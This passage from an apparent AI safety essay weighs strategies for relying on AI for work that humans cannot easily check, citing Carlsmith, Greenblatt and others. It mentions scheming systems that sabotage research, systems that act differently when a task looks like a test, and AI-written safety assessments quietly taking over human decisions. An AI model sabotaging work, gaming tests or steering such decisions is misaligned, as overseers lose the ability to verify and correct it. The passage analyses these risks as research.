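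This fits the table, because the work that AI would do first has a strong check. Strong checks also offer some protection if an AI system is scheming. Carlsmith would consider using such a system, temporarily and with great reluctance, only for work that people can check well enough to detect sabotage. He warns that reviewers in physics and biology have mostly never had to detect deliberate sabotage, so their good record is little evidence that they could.

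Using AI wherever checks are strong would also speed up research that makes AI more capable, because that research has plenty of measurable goals too. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability for this reason, especially when a failure appears only after days of work by an AI agent. Even checkable tasks involve judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI system that tests another for misconduct has to decide which behaviours to look for, and the number it reports doesn't show whether it chose well.

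### Use AI where the decisions matter most

The argument for the opposite priority is that the decisions hardest to check can matter most. Good security patches won't settle whether a government should slow down AI development, or whether a company's next model is safe enough to release. Few people could think these questions through, and the decisions may be needed before they finish. Greenblatt expects it to become increasingly impractical to avoid relying on AI for such decisions.

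But a decision's importance is no reason to trust advice about it. Under the delegation formula, a larger loss from each error weakens the case for delegating when reviewers miss most errors. AI can still be useful in the same example. If a system suggests that all ten studies rely on one theory, a researcher can read the studies to check. If the suggestion is false, the researcher loses a few hours, whereas false reassurance could lead to the release of a dangerous system. AI help is therefore much safer when it adds objections, options and sources that people can examine than when it gives a verdict. Some risk remains, because a system that supplies most of the objections also influences which questions people ask.

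### Train on checkable work and hope that the skill carries over

Developers could train AI on work that people can check and rely on the skill transferring to work that they can't. Models already write well, even though good writing has no clear criterion. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may not be evidence of such transfer, because people can easily tell good writing from bad and models could have learned it from human feedback. They doubt that human feedback would work where human judgement is systematically wrong.

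A developer could choose training tasks that resemble the real one. For example, if the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the training task could be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the system learns to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether the skill transferred, the developer would need to judge the experiments that the system designs, which the developer couldn't do in the first place.

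Developers can still gather indirect evidence. Carlsmith suggests training a system on easy problems, testing it on harder ones that people can barely check, and using the results to predict how well it will do on problems people can't check. Greenblatt would also weaken the supervision during training to see how much the system's work on hard tasks depends on that supervision. Both tests are misleading if the system behaves differently when a task looks like a test.

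Judging by the table, this approach is most defensible for forecasts, because the outcomes eventually show whether the skill transferred, and least defensible for strategic choices, where the right answer never becomes known. In the two studies of automated research, the same model made steady progress when it received a score after every attempt and did poor research when it received none. This is another reason for caution, but not a clean test of transfer, because the tasks and tools also differed.

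### Defer only to systems that judge well without feedback

Greenblatt looks further ahead, to a time when developers defer to AI for almost everything, including building successor systems and setting strategy. He would prefer much more time for safety work first, but thinks deferring in a hurry may be the best option left. The systems would need good judgement even on questions where feedback is poor or absent, and the developer would need separate evidence that the systems were not scheming.

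He proposes several ways to test for judgement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk have unpublished work on some of the most abstract problems in the field, and a system could try to reproduce or improve on it. Another test uses forecasting, where predictions can be checked against what happens. Developers would take a system they had never trained to forecast, give it enormous resources, and ask for the best forecasts it can make. To do well, it would have to notice its own weaknesses, perhaps train a copy of itself for the task, and weigh the results sensibly. This tests more than a record on ForecastBench does, because the system has to work out how to become good at something new.

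The table shows how far such tests can go. They cover questions that have answers, which leaves out the decisions that matter most. Greenblatt himself expects them to give useful signals but not a high level of assurance. One obstacle is that people might need years to check a project that would have taken them years to do.

Critics object that if human experts disagree so strongly about AI risk, nobody can tell which judgement an AI system should have. Greenblatt replies that several thoughtful researchers who disagree would each probably manage the situation acceptably. If so, a system only needs to judge as well as a thoughtful person, which is easier to test than whether it is right. Greenblatt also suggests giving copies of a model different ways of reasoning so that they are less likely to share blind spots, though they might still share deeper errors.

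He also accepts that people could keep the strategic choices at first and hand over other work one kind of task at a time. This arrangement matches the table best. A laboratory could let AI systems run most of its alignment experiments while its staff decide whether to deploy the next model. But if the staff only approve a safety assessment that the systems wrote, they have handed over most of the decision too. To keep control of the decision, they would have to identify the few assumptions the assessment depends on and try to disprove them themselves.
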